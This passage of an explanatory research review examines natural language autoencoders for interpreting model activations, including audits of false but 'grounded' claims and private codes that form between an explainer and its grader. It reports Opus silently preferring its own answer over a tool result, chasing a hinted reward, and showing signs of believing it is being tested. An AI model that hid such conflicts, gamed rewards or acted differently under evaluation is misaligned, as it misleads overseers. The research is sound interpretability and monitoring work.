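The conclusion about truth is weakened by Denamganaï's assumption that the verbalizer's original explanation is true and the edited version is false. In Lek and colleagues' tests, the source text did not support 93% of the claims made by a released autoencoder for the same model. In many of the pairs, both claims may therefore have been false, which would give no reason to expect a reconstructor to do better with either one. The measured angles do not depend on this assumption, and they show that changing a single claim hardly changes the score.

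### Do the recommended precautions help?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat FVE as proof that an explanation is true. They recommend reading explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and corroborating findings with other methods.

The researchers' data support the advice about themes. Claims about the general subject are more often correct than claims about specific details, and even the false claims are usually related to the text. In one investigation, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The explanations had referred to Russian well before the answer began, and before any obvious cue in the message. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The discovery did not depend on any single sentence in an explanation being exactly right. But themes are also what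 a reader can most easily get from the text itself, so this precaution works best where the autoencoder adds the least information. The Russian case is valuable because the text did not obviously suggest the theme.

The researchers compared explanations at the last ten tokens of a passage and found that claims repeated at several positions were more likely to be true. Repetition is a useful guide, but it doesn't independently confirm a claim. The same wrong guess can recur because one verbalizer writes all the explanations and neighbouring activations share much of their content.

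The researchers also tried using the reconstructor to check individual claims. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. The pattern was noisy for individual explanations. Šekrst and Geld argue that the pattern reflects how close a claim is to the right region of activation space, and that true claims matter more because they tend to be closest. Their reading explains why related false claims help more than unrelated ones, which truth alone would not explain. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning.

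Corroboration is the strongest of the three precautions. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. A separate method, which traces the influence of sparse autoencoder features, supported this. It found that a feature for "ends in 91" was active before the tool was called and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

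Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are missing where people most want the tool. Nobody can observe whether a model privately believes it is being tested. Anthropic reports signs of this belief in explanations for 26% of problems on a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. To validate the measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and the signs became less common or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would behave the same way.

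A further experiment makes formatting a less likely explanation. The researchers kept the prompts the same and added a vector to the activations or subtracted it from them. They computed the vector by comparing a prompt that says the model is being tested with one that does not. Explanations mentioned testing more often when they added the vector and less often when they subtracted it. This supports the claim that the verbalizer responds to a representation of being tested. It does not show that the model believes it is being tested, because a model can represent an idea without believing it.

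Šekrst and Geld propose using the reconstructor to make such checks routine. A researcher edits one claim in the explanation, turns the change into a vector, adds it to the model's activation and sees whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already done this in a test where they asked Opus for an odd number but hinted that even numbers earned a reward. Opus usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting vector, Opus gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld note that the vector might act like an instruction in the prompt, so the result shows that the model's internal state affects its choice, but not that the state is a belief.

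A failed check is harder to interpret because the reconstructor may have produced a poor vector. In the rhyme experiment, adding the difference between the two reconstructions often changed Opus's ending to "mouse". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus, although it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

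## Can an explainer and its grader develop a private code?

The reconstructor of a natural language autoencoder is trained together with the verbalizer it grades. Lek and colleagues describe how training therefore favours any wording that the current reconstructor can use, even if it is false. Over many rounds, this can produce wording that the reconstructor can use but that misleads everyone else.

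### How "red" can come to mean blue

Suppose a target model has two equally common activations, (1,0) for red things and (0,1) for blue things, and each explanation is a single word. The verbalizer writes "red" for every blue thing and "blue" for every red thing. The reconstructor can learn to turn "red" into (0,1) and "blue" into (1,0). Every reconstruction is then perfect, so FVE is 1, the same as if the verbalizer had used the words correctly.

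Given the same explanations, a reconstructor that learned the two words from correct descriptions turns "red" into (1,0), so its squared error on every blue thing is 2. Always guessing the average activation, (½,½), gives an error of ½, so FVE is 1 − 2/½ = −3.

A reversed code can grow from a small imbalance. Suppose red things have the activation (1, 0), blue things have (0, 1), and both are equally common. Early in training, the verbalizer writes "red" for 60% of blue things and 40% of red things, and "blue" for the rest. The reconstructor's best output for each word is the average of the activations that word was used for, which is (0.4, 0.6) for "red" and (0.6, 0.4) for "blue". For a blue thing, writing "red" gives an error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, while writing "blue" gives 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Training therefore makes "red" more likely for blue things, which moves the reconstructor's output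 for "red" closer to (0, 1) and makes the wrong word even more rewarding. If the percentages start the other way round, the same process leads to the correct words.

The warm start should help here, because a verbalizer that is usually right about a property already uses the correct word more often than the swapped one. It helps little with properties the verbalizer can only guess. The penalty for drifting from the warm-started verbalizer helps keep the text readable, but swapping "red" and "blue" leaves a sentence just as fluent.

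### Which claims does the score depend on?

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looks for private codes by changing one claim at a time. The score is based on the cosine between the reconstructed activation and the real one, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Dingeto rescales it so that 0 is the average for mismatched activations (the floor):

r = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor).

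The *grounding* of a claim is the drop in this score when an editor changes that claim to a false alternative and leaves everything else alone:

grounding = r(original explanation) − r(explanation with the claim changed).

If changing "trademark" to "copyright" in an explanation lowers its score from 0.84 to 0.80, the original claim's grounding is 0.04. Dingeto counts a claim as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold.

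In the colour example, changing "red" to "blue" in the explanation of a blue thing lowers the cosine from 1 to 0 with the original reconstructor, so the false word "red" is strongly grounded. With the independent reconstructor, the same change raises the cosine from 0 to 1. Grounding shows that a reconstructor relies on a word, but a separate check is needed to establish whether the word is true.

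Dingeto applied this audit to a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,517 specific claims from explanations of web text. The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

The result depends on careful editing. Dingeto tried one language model as an editor that changed only the intended claim in 68% of cases, and its oversized edits inflated grounding about sevenfold. The reported figures use edits from a different model, which were valid 99% of the time.

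The figure of about 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive to single claims. In a control, the activations were known to encode a topic, but the method detected it only 28% of the time. If the method missed specific claims at the same rate, the corrected figure would be about 7.5%, which is still low.

Changes to the whole explanation show what the score does depend on.

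| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

Most of the score remains after rewording, but it disappears when the content words are removed, so it seems to come from the general meaning, or gist. This may be partly because a single activation contains few details to report. After correcting for chance, linear probes recovered specific facts about the text with only 6% accuracy, compared with 18% for the gist.

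Dingeto also tried to train the verbalizer to make grounded claims. The training reward went up, but there was no improvement in the separate audit. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units used to calculate the reward.

### Private codes in invented worlds

Nobody knows everything that a language model's activation contains, so Dingeto built two artificial worlds in which the truth is known exactly. In the first, each text is a short story made from a template with five blanks: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The target model is a small transformer trained on 120,000 of these stories. The activation comes from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so it cannot contain those last two and the verbalizer can only guess them. The second world describes a marketplace, with different words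 and a less regular template.

In one story from the first world, shown in the table, Mia is in a forest with a compass and later juggles and finds a bead. The explanation scored 0.94.

| Word in the explanation | True? | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No (forest) | 0.10 |
| mirror | No (compass) | 0.11 |
| paint | No (juggle) | 0.14 |
| shell | No (bead) | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. "Paint" has the highest grounding even though the activation contains nothing about the activity, so the word must carry some other information about the activation. For example, it might help identify the name, which would also explain why changing "Mia" makes so little difference.

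Dingeto trained five autoencoders in the standard way, three on the story world and two on the marketplace, and private codes appeared in all five. For the coded blanks, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true ones.

An independent reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output then replaced the original one. The grounded share of claims in the coded blanks fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. The overall score fell by 0.17 to 0.38.

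If the new reconstructor were simply worse, the true claims should have lost their grounding too. A false word read in its ordinary sense should have low grounding, because replacing one wrong place with another usually brings the reconstruction neither closer to the forest nor further from it. The original reconstructor must therefore have learned a special use for these words. Another independent reconstructor, trained on descriptions with different phrasing and word order, gave nearly the same result, so the code does not depend on a shared sentence template.

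This kind of hidden message has precedents. Dingeto cites a 2017 paper in which CycleGAN, an image-translation network also trained by reconstruction, encoded hidden information in its output. Dingeto's autoencoders developed their codes without any reward for secrecy.

### Why a released autoencoder may have no such code

Denamganaï tested a released autoencoder for the same Qwen model, apparently the one that Dingeto audited, and expected to find a private code. Research has shown that artificial agents that learn to communicate while training together often adopt conventions that outsiders cannot follow.

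The first experiment separates two abilities. *Identification* is picking out which activation an explanation belongs to, and *discrimination* is telling a true explanation of an activation from a false one. The reader was the reconstructor, which, as the previous section described, always ranked the original explanation above those of other conversations but ranked it above near-copies with one false claim only about 60% of the time (35 conversations, where chance is 50%). The false claim barely affected identification. When choosing among 40 activations, the reader was right 94.9% of the time with a near-copy and 95.0% with the original.

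Denamganaï relates this to the training objective, which compares each reconstruction with one activation and doesn't require an explanation to rule out a false alternative. The reader did respond slightly to meaning. Mechanically swapping single words, without ensuring that a claim became false, gave results at chance (48% to 51%).

A private code could also have produced the weak discrimination. An outside model wrote the false claims, so the reconstructor might have reacted to their unfamiliar wording instead of their meaning. Denamganaï had the outside model reword explanations from 60 conversations while keeping every claim. Rewording moved the reconstruction by a median of 2.1% of the angle between it and the reconstruction from another conversation's explanation, and the reworded explanations identified their activations as well as the originals did. Shuffling the words moved it by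 15.2%, so the reconstructor relies more on word order than on the exact choice of words.

The test did not completely rule out a private code. The outside model's wording did slightly more damage than equally large changes made with the verbalizer's own preferred words. In 5% of cases, rewording did more than 25% damage, and nothing in the text identified these cases in advance. The outside model is also a version of Qwen, so it may share some of the autoencoder's tendencies.

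Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. They still think hidden codes would probably appear with enough optimisation.

Rewording works well as a test for codes that depend on particular words, but it can miss a code that changes what words mean. In the colour example, a paraphrase might turn "red" into "crimson", and a French translation would turn it into "rouge". The reconstructor is built from a language model that already represents these words as similar, so it might decode all of them as blue. The code would then pass both tests and fail only with an independent reconstructor. Neither Dingeto nor Denamganaï reports trying an independent reconstructor on the released autoencoder. Doing so could also show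 whether the false-start autoencoder in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* relied on a code or on the few correct words it kept.

Dingeto's audit of the released autoencoder provides some of the missing evidence. A private code has to be grounded, because the reconstructor must rely on it. If only a few per cent of specific claims are grounded, the details can carry little of such a code, although the audit has low sensitivity and may have missed some grounded claims.

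The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The training objective does not measure truth in either setting, but the reconstructor mostly ignores false details in the released autoencoder and uses them in the invented worlds. The difference probably comes from how much other information an explanation can contain. Web texts differ in subject, style and many other ways, so a few short paragraphs can identify an activation by the text's gist. The invented stories all have the same gist and differ mainly in five words, so those words have to carry nearly all of the information.

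Denamganaï regards the reconstructor as the most favourable reader possible, because it trained with the verbalizer and its output is compared with the real activation. But that comparison uses only cosine similarity, which discards some of the information in the output. A small probe trained on the reconstructor's output could tell original explanations from reworded ones 90% of the time, compared with 53% for cosine similarity. Denamganaï has not yet tested whether such a probe can also tell true claims from false ones. If it cannot, Denamganaï proposes adding a training reward for explanations that distinguish true accounts from close false ones.

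### Training the target model instead

Dingeto's remedy changes the model under study. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers (heads) to the target model during training. Each head reads the activation and predicts chosen content, such as the place in the story. The model trains on

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × head loss,

where w sets how much the heads matter. This pushes the model to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read. To check the result, Dingeto always uses newly trained probes, since the model might adapt to its own heads.

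In the invented worlds, the new probes read the chosen content perfectly, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). New autoencoders trained on these models described the chosen content correctly almost every time, and none of the five runs produced a private code. For the story about Mia, the explanation now mentioned the forest and the compass, each with a grounding above 0.3.

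Dingeto argues that codes cannot form because the heads read the activation directly, with no text in between. This claim is too strong, since the verbalizer and the reconstructor still communicate through text. A more likely reason that codes don't form is that the verbalizer can now state the content correctly from the start, so training reinforces the correct words.

The remedy worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. For this model, the chosen content was whether each of 64 common content words had appeared in the recent text.

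| | Without heads | With heads |
|---|---|---|
| New probe's AUC for the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Stated words that are true | 6% | 44% |
| Words in the text that the explanation states | 7% | 29% |
| Stated words that are grounded (threshold 0.02) | 48% | 78% |

Explanations became much more accurate, but more than half of the stated words were still false. The gap between grounded and true words narrowed only from 42 to 33 percentage points, so the reconstructor continued to rely on false wording. Dingeto does not report results for this model with an independent reconstructor swapped in, so it is unclear how much of that wording is a private code.

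For 64 words, the language-modelling loss rose by about 0.010 nats, which is within the margin of error. For 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. When Dingeto continued training without the heads, most of the improvement in the probes disappeared within 250 steps, but applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved most of it.

The probes can also check the explanations. In one test, an adversary replaced a true word with whichever false word kept the reconstruction score highest. The score fell about 87% less than it would have with a random false word. A probe on the activation still separated false words from true ones with an AUC of 0.95 on the model trained with heads, compared with 0.51 on the model without them. For words that the heads had not covered, the model trained with heads had no advantage (0.66 against 0.70).

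This makes the remedy useful when developers know in advance what they want to monitor. But natural language autoencoders are attractive largely because nobody has to choose the questions beforehand, and RECAP loses that advantage for the content it protects. RECAP also shows only that the model stores the content, not that the model uses it. When Dingeto replaced the activation that held the content, the model's behaviour barely changed.

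### Does a larger reconstructor help?

Dingeto tested the effect of size on Pythia-160M by comparing reconstructors with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The larger one did not make the explanations more accurate. Depending on the version, 44% to 63% of the stated words were true, while a probe that found the same share of the words in the text was right about 80% of the time. Directly rewarding true statements did not close the gap either. In another version, the chosen words could be read from the explaining model's hidden state just before it wrote, yet its explanations were only 56% to 63% accurate. The model therefore seems to lose accuracy when it puts the information into words, and a more capable grader does not correct this.

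In the colour example, a small reconstructor can learn that "red" means blue, and a larger one can learn it just as well. This suggests that extra capacity doesn't make the true word work better than the false one. The true word does work better with an independent reconstructor that learned the words from correct descriptions.

However, the evidence on size is limited. The comparison measured how often the explanations were true, and Dingeto did not vary the reconstructor's size in the invented worlds, where the codes were clearest. Both reconstructors were also larger than the 160-million-parameter target model, so the test does not show what happens with a weak one. Training the pair longer, with larger adapters (the small sets of weights that training adjusts), raised the share of true words from 44% to 57%, but this changed both the amount of training and the capacity. The Claude autoencoders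 cannot settle the question either, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave each one a different training budget and advise against treating the results as a controlled comparison of scale.
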